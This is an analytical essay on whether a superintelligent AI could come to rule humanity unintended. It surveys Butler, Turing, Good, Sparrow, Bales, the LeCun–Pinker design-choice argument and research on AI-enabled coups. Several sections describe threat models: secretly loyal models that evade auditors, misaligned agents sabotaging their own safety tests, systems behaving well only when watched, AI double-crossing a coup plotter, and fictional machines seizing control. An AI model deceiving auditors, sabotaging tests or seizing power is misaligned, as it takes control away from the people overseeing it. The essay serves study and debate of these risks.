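# Whether a superintelligent AI could rule humanity without its developers' interference

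## What superintelligence is, and what it would mean for one to rule

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Such a system would outperform the best lawyers, the best generals and the best people in nearly every other kind of mental work, so a program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else doesn't qualify. It would also go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as proficiently as the most competent humans. A superintelligence, they write, might be as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice. The leading models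 of December 2026 exceed human experts in some fields, and a few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived, but no system is yet superior in virtually all fields.

People disagree about whether such a system could come to rule humanity without its developers intending it to. The developers are the people or company that build, train and first deploy the system. The debate uses a few technical terms.

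An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about some outcome. A program that trades shares all year to raise the value of a fund is an agent, but a program that converts pounds into dollars is not. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to a final goal. If someone takes a second job to pay for a visit to her sister, the visit is her final goal and the wages are an instrumental one. Wages would help with many other plans too, and some researchers think that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power, a thesis they call instrumental convergence.

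Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They run it on examples or tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its results improve by some measure. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described an early case, a checkers program that periodically reviewed its past games and worked out which weighting of the factors it considered would have best fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it played markedly better than the person who had programmed it.

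Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system acts on and those its developers meant it to have. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The machinery works perfectly, but the owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A safeguard is any feature of an AI's goals, training or surroundings that people put there to prevent harmful behaviour or to allow its correction, such as a rule that halts the bottling line once the warehouse is full.

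### From Butler to Good

The worry that machines could come to rule people is older than the computer. In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, using the name Cellarius, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He described machinery as a new kingdom of life that evolves through its usefulness to man, as animals evolve through natural selection. People keep improving machines because better machines serve them better, until, without anyone intending it, man becomes to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected the machines' rule to be "beneficent", since they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. The letter is partly a joke (Butler imagines steam engines courting), but it ends seriously, with a call to destroy every machine. If his readers found this impossible, Butler wrote, their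 servitude had already begun.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's idea in 1951. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from that year, in which Turing considered turning off the power "at strategic moments" and thought that even if this worked, people would feel greatly humbled. Turing inferred control directly from intellectual superiority, without saying what would move the machines to take it.

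In 1960, Wiener argued that people should reject "in its entirety" the common view that nothing can come out of a machine which someone has not put into it, and that a man-made machine must therefore stay open to human interference at any time. He gave two reasons. Learning machines do things their designers did not foresee, as the checkers program had shown. They also work faster than people can follow, so human criticism may arrive long after it could have helped. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a program that surprises its author at checkers still only plays checkers, and its author can switch it off between moves. The second is harder to answer, because even someone standing next to a working switch may not know in time that they need to use it.

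Irving John Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, leading either to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the cliché that a computer does only what its program tells it to do was becoming less convincing, because programs had found some proofs better than any their programmers would have thought of. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Since designing machines is one of those activities,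 such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The proviso is strange because it makes human control depend on the machine's own advice, and Good gave no method for meeting it. He still thought that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. He judged that it would be worth more to the world than the economist John Maynard Keynes, although "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

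Some people think machines would rule only if someone deliberately designed or directed them to (the design-choice view). Others think a superintelligence could come to rule even if no developer intended or directed it (the autonomous-rule view).

The attitude that Wiener attacked is an ancestor of the design-choice view. Rendall and colleagues give a recent statement of the autonomous-rule view. A state that built superintelligence first might hope to stand at the top of the international order, they write, but a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". The argument that philosophers discuss most is that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking.

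### What counts as rule

Both views use the word "rule", and the word covers several things that can come apart.

Influence, control of outcomes and holding office are different things, and an AI could control a great deal without holding any office. A newspaper has influence because it changes what people decide, though they still make the decisions. Engineers who dam a river control what happens to the farms downstream without giving the farmers orders. Holding an office may bring little control, as with a constitutional monarch who signs every law but decides almost nothing.

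Some power over people is legitimate authority. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales borrows the political theorist Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach. The coach decides how the players train and which positions they play, with their consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the team but does not disempower it.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit treats domination as the opposite of freedom. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his definition: one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to the other. In Pettit's sense, interference is arbitrary when the stronger party can interfere at will and nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. A tax interferes with people's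 choices, but it is not arbitrary if citizens can contest it and remove the government that imposed it. One party can dominate another without ever interfering. A slave whose easygoing master lets him do as he likes is still dominated, because he acts only with his master's permission.

Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applies this to superintelligence. He begins from a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that once computers got control people would survive at their sufferance, and with luck might be kept as pets. Much work on AI risk tries to make the luck more certain by building "friendly" AI that cares about human welfare. Sparrow thinks that this would leave the main trouble untouched. His argument runs as follows:

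1. One party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it has any wish to.
2. Power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it can contest its use and, if they remain unconvinced, stop it.
3. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
4. So people could not stop it, however kindly it behaved, and it would dominate them.
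5. People whom another party dominates are not free.
6. So even a benevolent superintelligence would leave humanity unfree.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

Premise 3 is an assumption about capacity that Sparrow takes from the literature on superintelligence, where he calls it "an article of faith". A reader who expects people to keep an effective check on such systems can reject the argument at this premise. A better objection grants the premise but imagines a superintelligence that never wants to act against human interests and never wants to change what it wants. If its will is fixed against interfering, it is hard to see in what sense it can interfere at will. Sparrow replies that such a machine could still harm people *if* it wanted to, and that this is enough for domination.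 He adds that freedom would be safe only if the machine *could not* act against people, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that a system with such limits would count as an agent, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence.

This reply concedes more than Sparrow seems to notice. He set out to show that even a benevolent AI would dominate people, whatever engineers achieve, but his conclusion now depends on whether engineers can build a certain kind of limit. That is a technical question, which political philosophy can do little to settle. He has another reply that doesn't depend on the answer. A machine with fixed motives would also have a fixed idea of what human interests are, while people's own idea of them changes. If people came to disagree with the machine, they would have no way to appeal. Pettit's standard requires that people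 can contest the power over them, so a guardian that nobody can overrule fails it even if the guardian is perfectly reliable.

Bales mentions another possible solution, in which a group of AI systems sets up institutions that limit what any of them can do to people. This would meet Pettit's standard only if people could use those institutions themselves. Otherwise, they would be under the power of a group of AI systems instead of a single one. Bales also notes that some would deny that power disempowers anyone if it is never used, and he leaves that dispute open.

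The most useful definition of rule for this dispute is narrower than Pettit's. An AI rules if it has lasting power to settle the decisions that matter most to humanity, people cannot take that power back, and the AI uses it. A superintelligence that could override every government but never did would dominate humanity without ruling it. Sparrow's argument conflates whether a machine would be able to rule with whether anything would move it to do so, and the narrower definition separates these questions. Rule in this sense need not be cruel or begin with force.

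Four cases show where the edges are.

A thermostat does not rule, because the temperature of a room is not among the decisions that matter most to humanity, and anyone can turn the dial. This is true even though it controls the temperature on its own and behaves as if it wanted something, much as Good remarked in 1962 that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated".

Markets are a harder case because prices determine which towns keep their factories and where families can afford to live, and no single person can undo the result. But a market is not an agent with goals, and nobody holds the power it exerts. Governments can also tax, ration or close a market, and often do. If governments lost that ability, people would lose control of a large part of their future, but they would not have a ruler, because nobody would have gained that control.

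Suppose a law requires a central bank to set interest rates by a formula, using the latest figures for prices and employment. The formula determines rates that affect millions of people, and the bank's officials have no say, but the power belongs to the legislature that wrote the law and can repeal it. If the law somehow became impossible to repeal, people would lose control of the decision for good. It would still be odd to say that the formula ruled them, because it would only be carrying out a choice that some legislators once made. Similarly, if an AI only executed its developers' instructions, the developers would be the rulers. The case is different when a system reaches decisions that its makers neither chose nor foresaw, because there is no one else to whom those decisions can obviously be attributed. Good suggested in 1962 that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement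 when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

The last case is an AI adviser whose advice ministers always take. They sign every order, and the adviser holds no post. Good imagined machines that make political and economic suggestions, and joked that, if the suggestions were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", society would at last have an effective deus ex machina. Wiener saw a precedent in ancient Rome, where a clever Greek slave must often have "dominated the actions of his master". Always taking advice does not amount to being ruled, since a patient may follow her doctor's advice for forty years and remain free to see another doctor. Whether the adviser rules depends on whether the ministers could refuse its advice. If they could work the question out for themselves, or get a second opinion worth having, it has only influence. But if they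 have lost the staff and the skill to govern without it, they cannot refuse, and the adviser rules even if it never seized power. This is handover, in which people give decisions to machines step by step until they can no longer take them back.

### Takeover and disempowerment

Rule by handover differs from takeover, in which one AI, or several together, gain such power against the will of the people who held it. Both differ from disempowerment, in which humanity loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone else gains that ability.

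Bales uses "takeover" for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He also lists two ways humanity could be disempowered without a takeover. A small group of people might use AI to seize power over everyone else, or AI might spread into so many parts of life that the world becomes too complex for people to understand and steer.

Bales also denies that AI systems which gain power must take it from people. He distinguishes two senses of the word. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing any, contrary to the quick argument's assumption that if one party has power, another does not. A researcher who grows rich by discovering a cure for cancer can do more than before, and so can the patients. Instrumental convergence is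 a thesis about power-to, because it holds that money and technology help with almost any goal. It does not follow that machines which acquire them will hold power over people, and an argument that switches from one sense to the other is invalid.

Bales then finds two sound ways to bridge the gap. An AI might want power over people because their labour is useful to it or because they might shut it down. Or its pursuit of power-to might harm people as a side effect, if it took resources they need. The harm could take three forms. He calls illegitimate power over people *domination*, the loss of their capacity to build good lives *incapacitation*, and humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation *disenfranchisement*. The third comes closest to what "rule" means here. The forms can occur separately. In one of his examples, people keep most of Earth's resources and flourish there,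 while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation in which people have no say. Humanity would still govern itself on Earth but would be disenfranchised at the largest scale.

Bales argues that how bad things get depends mainly on the scope of the AI's goals. A system trying to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, could use nearly everything in civilisation, while one that only has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute could use very little of it. He also argues that controlling people would be both possible and worth the trouble only for an AI of intermediate ability, in what he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI could not get such power, and a much stronger one might not need it, because it could do all the work itself and would have nothing to fear. Even in the zone, trade might serve the AI better than force, since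 people who are attacked fight back and may have AI systems of their own to help them. The second route, through resources, does not depend on the zone, because an AI with limitless goals could take what people need to live whether or not they obeyed it.

He concludes that disempowerment would be a serious prospect if the strongest assumptions about AI held, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. The distinctions do not depend on that conclusion. Someone who thinks a violent takeover is far-fetched can still fear disempowerment, and would have to work out which kind they fear.

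### Could, would by default, and will

Suppose someone leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove. The oil could catch fire, and it would if nobody came back to the kitchen. Whether it *will* depends on whether somebody comes back, which we can't work out from chemistry.

The claims that a superintelligence *could* rule humanity, that it *would by default*, and that it *will* need different kinds of support. Showing that it *could* rule without anyone intending it requires a possible course of events that ends in its rule. This is easy if "possible" means only free of contradiction, and much harder if it means achievable with technology that people might really build. Showing that it *would by default* requires evidence about what usually happens when developers build such systems by ordinary methods and take no special precautions. The claim that it *will* is a forecast, which depends on whether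 anyone builds a superintelligence at all, what safeguards surround it, and how governments and companies behave in the meantime.

Butler predicted outright that machines would become supreme, calling it "simply a question of time". Good stated a condition in his proviso but made no prediction. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, for two reasons. He is sceptical of parts of the argument for power-seeking, which bears on what would happen by default. He also expects people to act to reduce the risk, but that bears only on what will happen, so someone could agree and still think that the default is disaster.

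The design-choice view is a stronger claim than the autonomous-rule view. The autonomous-rule view, as stated, is only that rule without intent could happen. The design-choice view is an "only if" claim, so a single realistic course of events in which machines came to rule unintended would refute it. Someone drawn to it may hold a weaker view, that systems built in the ordinary way would not come to rule. That weaker view is compatible with the autonomous-rule view, so two people who argue over them may not disagree.

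## What counts as interference by the developers

Every AI has makers, so none could come to rule without any human contribution at all. What matters is which contributions count as interference. Someone who insists that people would have to be behind a ruling AI may have any of four claims in mind:

- (A) Its developers must have caused it to exist.
- (B) Someone must have steered it while it gained power.
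- (C) Someone must have built it to rule.
- (D) Someone must have left out precautions that were available.

Suppose a dog bites a postman. The owner must have acquired the dog at some point, and A requires nothing more. She may also have set it on him (B) or trained it to attack visitors (C), or she may only have left the gate open (D).

Claim A is trivially true, but it implies nothing about what the developers intended. A dictator's parents caused him to exist, but that doesn't mean they planned his coup.

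Claims B and C both contradict the autonomous-rule view. If B is true, an AI could gain power only while someone steered it, so it could not come to rule undirected. If C is true, an AI could rule only because someone built it for that purpose, so it could not come to rule unintended. The design-choice view is slightly weaker than either claim, since its defenders need only hold that every case would involve either steering or design. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who sees no reason to build machines with a drive for self-preservation, is among the best-known defenders of a view close to C.

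Claim D is compatible with the autonomous-rule view, because a developer can skip a test out of haste or ignorance without wanting anyone to lose power. D may even be false, since perhaps no precaution except not building the system would have worked. If not building it counts as a precaution, D is true whenever the developers had a choice, which makes it almost as uninformative as A.

Much of the dispute arises because defenders of C shift to defending D. A critic of C describes an accident in which a system with a harmless task takes control as a means to completing it. The defender replies that competent engineers would have fitted a safeguard, so the accident would be the engineers' own doing. That is true in one sense, but it doesn't support C, because the defender has conceded that an AI could rule even though nobody wanted it to, and has added only that somebody would be to blame.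 A better reply is that engineers will in fact fit the safeguards and that the safeguards will work, a forecast that evidence about engineering could support or undermine.

### Three stories

Fiction cannot show what real machines would do, but it can show whether the four claims come apart.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), great computers called the Machines plan the world's economy. The first law for all Asimov's robots, including the Machines, is that they may not harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Small errors appear in the plan, such as too much steel and a canal behind schedule. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making them on purpose to ease their opponents out of positions of influence, because humanity would suffer if it lost the Machines. By the end, people no longer decide their own future.

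Nobody steered the Machines into this position or built them for it. Even D is doubtful, since the designers did install a precaution, and the Machines came to rule by applying it to humanity as a whole. Asimov's robots must also obey people, but the law about harm takes priority. A critic could say that the designers should have put obedience first, but then the Machines would have carried out harmful orders.

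In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor whose discoveries led to a terrible war builds robots to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. He makes the robots' controls tamper-proof because he doesn't trust people to leave them alone. The robots forbid one risky activity after another and operate on the brains of people who are unhappy about it, and the inventor tries and fails to destroy them.

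D is plainly true here, since he blocked the means of correction himself. C is harder to judge. He wanted the robots to prevent war whether or not people agreed, which is a lasting power over a very important decision, but he never wanted them to run everyone's life, as they ended up doing.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, demands a link to it, and launches missiles when the two governments cut the link. Its designer spends much of the rest of the book trying to disarm it. The government deliberately gave Colossus the means to rule, so in a sense it put the computer in power, but it intended Colossus to deter a war, not to rule.

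All three writers decided how their machines would behave. Their stories refute C as a claim about what is conceivable, but someone could still defend it as a claim about machines that engineers can build.

### Coups with AI

Deliberate interference is a danger regardless of who is right about accidents. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence as separate risks. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries much more about people using AI against one another than about AI turning on everyone. Franzen is only comparing risks, so someone who thinks humans are the greater danger can still accept that an AI could come to rule without human direction.

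The most detailed study is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills a coup requires, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they identify three risk factors.

One form of interference is an AI workforce with *singular loyalty* to a leader. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If machines that obey only the dictator replace them, refusals and strikes no longer constrain the dictator. Nobody has to be planning a coup when these systems are built, because the intention to seize power can come later. A head of state may want obedient systems for everyday reasons. In a crisis, an army may rush out robots that follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, before anyone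 has settled which takes priority when they conflict.

Another form of interference is *secret loyalty*. The head of an AI company could replace its researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build its successors to be secretly loyal to him too. Eventually, later generations might pass an army's security tests, enter service and carry out a coup on his orders.

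The remaining factor is *exclusive access*, in which a few people have far stronger AI than anyone else. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800. A small group with such a workforce could develop weapons in secret or break into military robots already in service.

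These factors reinforce one another. A system secretly loyal to one person could do its best work for him and deliberately perform badly for everyone else, so only he could use the full abilities of a product that thousands of people use. He also would not need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. The strongest part of the argument is that automation would remove this protection unless someone designed a replacement. But the argument requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and both kinds of loyalty matter only if governments and armies give such AI important posts. The study predicts pressure to make those systems obey the law and not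 only their leaders.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, its *principal*, without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. In an experiment the paper cites, Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a freely downloadable model, to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access, who could see only what the models did, could not tell them from ordinary ones. Interrogating the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. These loyalties were narrow, and it is still an open question whether anyone can build a model that uses its own judgement to serve a principal across many situations.

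Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of that paper, counts a loyalty only if someone caused it intentionally. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a hidden motive from its aim, so it also allows for accidental loyalty. Something like this may have happened in July 2025, when users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it had not intended this, and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. So even a model's devotion to one person may not be evidence that someone designed it deliberately.

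Deliberate plots are in some ways easier to stop than accidents. According to the same essay, a plotter has to tamper with the training process from outside, which leaves traces. The threat of punishment may also work, because a plotter has a career and liberty to lose. Auditors can list the few people a plotter might want a model to serve. But a plotter can study the audits and practise until a model passes them. Forethought therefore recommends several independent barriers, including military AI from more than one supplier and off-switches that work whatever the AI has learned.

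### Who would rule after such a coup

If a coup of this kind succeeds, the leader rules, with the AI systems as instruments, only if they would lay down their weapons when the leader told them to. Otherwise the systems rule, even if the leader gave every order during the coup and still signs the decrees. The leader may not know which is true, because a loyal system and one waiting for a better moment to disobey would behave alike for as long as obedience served them both.

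A plotter who wants a loyal AI faces much the same technical problem as a developer who wants a safe one, since both must give a system a particular goal and be sure that the system has adopted it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes how both could lose if the plotter hands power to apparently loyal systems that turn out to have a different hidden goal. Forethought also acknowledges that the systems behind a successful coup might later seize power for themselves. A plotter would struggle to prevent this, because most people would oppose the plot and so could not help monitor the systems. The essay suggests that many plotters would nonetheless accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

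In a double-cross, a plotter steers the machines to power and they then rule on their own account, though nobody built them to do so. This would be a counterexample to C but not to B. People who had guarded against only the plotter or only the machines would be only partly prepared for it.

The leader could also lose control of systems that really were loyal. Loyalty to him might mean obeying his instructions or promoting his values, and these conflict if he gives an order that would defeat his own aims. It might also mean loyalty to him as he was when he launched the coup or as he is twenty years later. If the systems recognise him by a password or by his way of writing, a rival who learns the password or imitates his writing may take control of them.

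The dictator's AI systems could keep ruling after his death. Forethought warns that coup leaders could deploy AI to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. At first the systems would only be carrying out his choices, as the central bank's formula carries out the legislators'. But eventually they would have to settle matters he had never considered, with nobody left to ask. The dictatorship he intended could then become rule by AI, which nobody had intended.

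### When the developers are not the ones steering

The person who directs an AI to seize power need not have developed it. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download a model, run it and train it further, and the company cannot take it back. If a user directed such a model to seize power and it succeeded, it would literally rule without its developers' interference, since they neither designed it for this nor steered it. But a person would still have directed it. The autonomous-rule view would be much less interesting if this case were enough to prove it, so it is better read as the claim that an AI could come to rule without *anyone* intending or directing it.

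Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that if many people had access to a superintelligence, any one of them could try to use it to subjugate the rest. This plan depends on the AI being aligned well enough to carry it out, so many of the techniques that make AI systems do what people want would also make them more useful to a would-be tyrant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment need not always increase the risk of such misuse, but that many current methods plausibly do.

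Whether publishing a model's weights counts as leaving out a precaution, in the sense of D, depends on the danger being considered. Publishing the weights gives people who mean harm access to the model, but it also makes exclusive access less likely, and a lone user would face many others with the same model. That protection is incomplete because a group with much more computing power could still run far more copies.

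It is also becoming less clear who the developer is. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents now write more than 90% of the code added to the codebase of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by its model Claude rose from under 1% to 26%. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity each week, and people review about 50 of them. Human staff still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, so for now the company remains the developer in the ordinary sense. Leading companies expect AI agents to be developing their own successors without human direction or review sometime between 2027 and 2028.

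Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company could unknowingly hand this work to a misaligned agent. The agent might then make its successors misaligned too, and sabotage the tests meant to reveal it. In that case an AI, rather than a human being, would have designed the later systems to seize power. A defender of C could hardly cite this as support, because the reassurance in C is that people are safe unless some person chooses otherwise. "Someone" in these claims therefore has to mean a human being.

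### Responsibility without intention

Joanna Bryson, who studies ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, holds that an AI's agency and standing are design decisions for which people remain responsible. People choose what to build, what to allow on the market, and which rights and duties the law attaches to it. No fact about intelligence determines what place machines must have in society. In *Engineering and Responsibility*, Bryson (2025) rejects talk of humans and AI "co-evolving" because people engineer AI, and so have a different kind of responsibility for it than any they have towards evolution. The same objection would apply to Butler's picture of machinery as a new kingdom of life.

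Bryson helped write a set of British principles for robotics that put this into practice. In a later blog post, Bryson (2025) describes them as a revision of Asimov's laws, which make the robots responsible. Three of the five principles concern the responsibility of developers, and the other two concern that of owners and operators. She also opposes legal personhood for AI, which she thinks would make AI the ultimate shell company, presumably because the people behind a machine could shift their liabilities onto it.

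Even if people are always answerable for what an AI does, it does not follow that they chose it. Bryson would hold the owner or operator responsible for what a machine does, and the manufacturer when it malfunctions, though the manufacturer did not intend the malfunction. Ordinary morality works the same way. Someone who keeps a tiger must answer for it if it mauls a neighbour, even if she wanted it to stay in its cage. Bryson (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, gives the more modern case of ordinary users who give control of their passwords and credit cards to systems that nobody has validated. If the money disappears, they will bear some responsibility for a loss they did not intend.

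Bryson's position therefore supports holding people to account for the omissions in D, but it does not support C. In slides for the same talk, Bryson (2026) summarises Good and Bostrom's idea of superintelligence as partly about "unintended consequences derived in pursuit of designed priorities". She replies that the intelligence explosion is "us", meaning humans enhanced by AI. That shifts attention to what people do with AI, but the unintended consequences could still occur.

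She disagrees with the autonomous-rule view about control, treating artefacts and the ethical systems in which people place them as subject to human control. People do control a machine's standing, because a society can refuse to recognise it as a legal person whatever it does. But it is not obvious that they can control its power, since Colossus needed no legal rights to give orders once it had the missiles.

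Keeping people answerable is still useful in practice, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a motive to take precautions. But if an AI did come to rule, the courts might no longer be able to make anyone pay, so the threat of liability would be weakest for the most serious accident.

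## The argument that machines would rule only if designed to

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave the best-known defence of the design-choice view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article that Scientific American published in 2019. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case a year earlier in *We're told to fear robots* (2018). Neither article sets the argument out in steps, but together they amount to this:

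1. In people and other animals, the drive to dominate comes from natural selection.
2. AI systems did not come from natural selection.
3. Intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal and does not supply the goal.
4. So an AI will have a drive to dominate only if someone puts one in.
5. Competent engineers will not put one in.
6. So machines will not come to rule people, unless someone sets out to make them do it.

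Step 4 is close to the design-choice view, and step 5 adds a forecast about engineers. LeCun and Zador conclude that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command". Pinker compares the fear of a robot takeover to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

### Where a drive to dominate could come from

LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns or flight do, but does not produce a drive to dominate. Orangutans are very intelligent and live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest mate. LeCun and Zador add that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Pinker had already traced despots to "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one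 species of primate, in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015).

The comparison is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to dominate. It is much weaker evidence about where else such a wish could come from, because every animal in it evolved. According to the line under the article's headline, AI never needed to evolve, "so it didn't develop the survival instinct". But the fact that evolution produces a survival instinct doesn't mean that nothing else can. Evolution also gave birds flight, and aeroplanes fly without having evolved. Step 4 doesn't follow unless natural selection and deliberate design are the only ways a machine could get such a drive.

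A machine might also acquire a drive to rule through imitation. LeCun (2026) estimates in *World Models*, a set of lecture slides, that a large language model is trained on about 20 trillion words, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. Evolved creatures wrote that text, and much of it is about people who cling to life and compete for power. A model that learns to write like people might also learn to act like them, even if nobody meant to teach it that.

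The premise that AI systems are not products of natural selection has been true so far but may not stay true. Selection needs only variation and a process that keeps some variants and discards others. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks competition among companies and armies already works this way. In his view, the market keeps the most successful systems and drops the rest, so the survivors would eventually be selfish and seek dominance, like other products of selection.

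The article itself answers that AI development looks more like dog breeding. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have selected so strongly against aggression that most breeds are friendly. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and customers want systems that are safe and polite. On this account, only blind selection tends to produce selfishness.

This is a good reply to the claim that competition must breed selfish machines, but the comparison has two weak points. The article quotes Darwin's remark that human breeders can act "only on external and visible characters". Developers who choose between systems by their behavior in tests face a similar limit, since a system that behaves well only when watched would pass as easily as one that always does. The comparison also depends on people controlling reproduction. The article's evidence for this is that GPT-4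 was not spawning GPT-5 on its own, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. People still decide which models to release, but if they stopped, AI would be feral by the article's own definition.

Even when people do the selecting, they don't always remove an instinct they don't want. After thousands of years of breeding, cattle still kick and bellow when someone tries to slaughter them. The article's ideal is an AI that doesn't resist being switched off at all, like the talking cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels that wants diners to eat it. That is a sensible goal, but developers would still have to achieve it.

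### What intelligence leaves open

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that intelligence does not give a machine particular goals. Pinker writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He imagines machines like the shmoos in an American comic strip, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. But intelligence does not make a machine kind or obedient either. Bostrom defends a very similar premise, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, and uses it to argue that a superintelligence might care about nothing people value. The premise supports neither view without an explanation of what will determine the machine's goals.

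Pinker sometimes seems to forget this. He discusses stories in which an AI follows an instruction literally, with disastrous results. One machine floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another tries to make people happy by covering the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He calls such stories "self-refuting", partly because he thinks no machine could be brilliant enough to do these things and stupid enough to misunderstand the request. He writes that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to interpret what a speaker means.

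He is right about understanding. Current language models rarely make the kind of mistake he has in mind, such as picking up the head waiter in response to "Grab the waiter". But he had accused his opponents of confusing "beliefs with desires", and his own reply does the same. A machine could know what the town's residents want without caring whether they drown, just as a lawyer who looks for loopholes understands what the legislators meant. A machine that acts on what people mean, and not merely on what they said, does so because its training gave it the motive.

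The claim that competent engineers will not install a drive to dominate is also true but insufficient. In a 2016 Facebook post, LeCun wrote that taking over the world would require an AGI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". He tagged the post as not really serious, though he has repeated its main point since. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolence, and that the worry was about goals that do harm incidentally. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had written that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. In the dam example, the objective covers the water level but leaves out the town, so the town can flood without any engineer intending harm.

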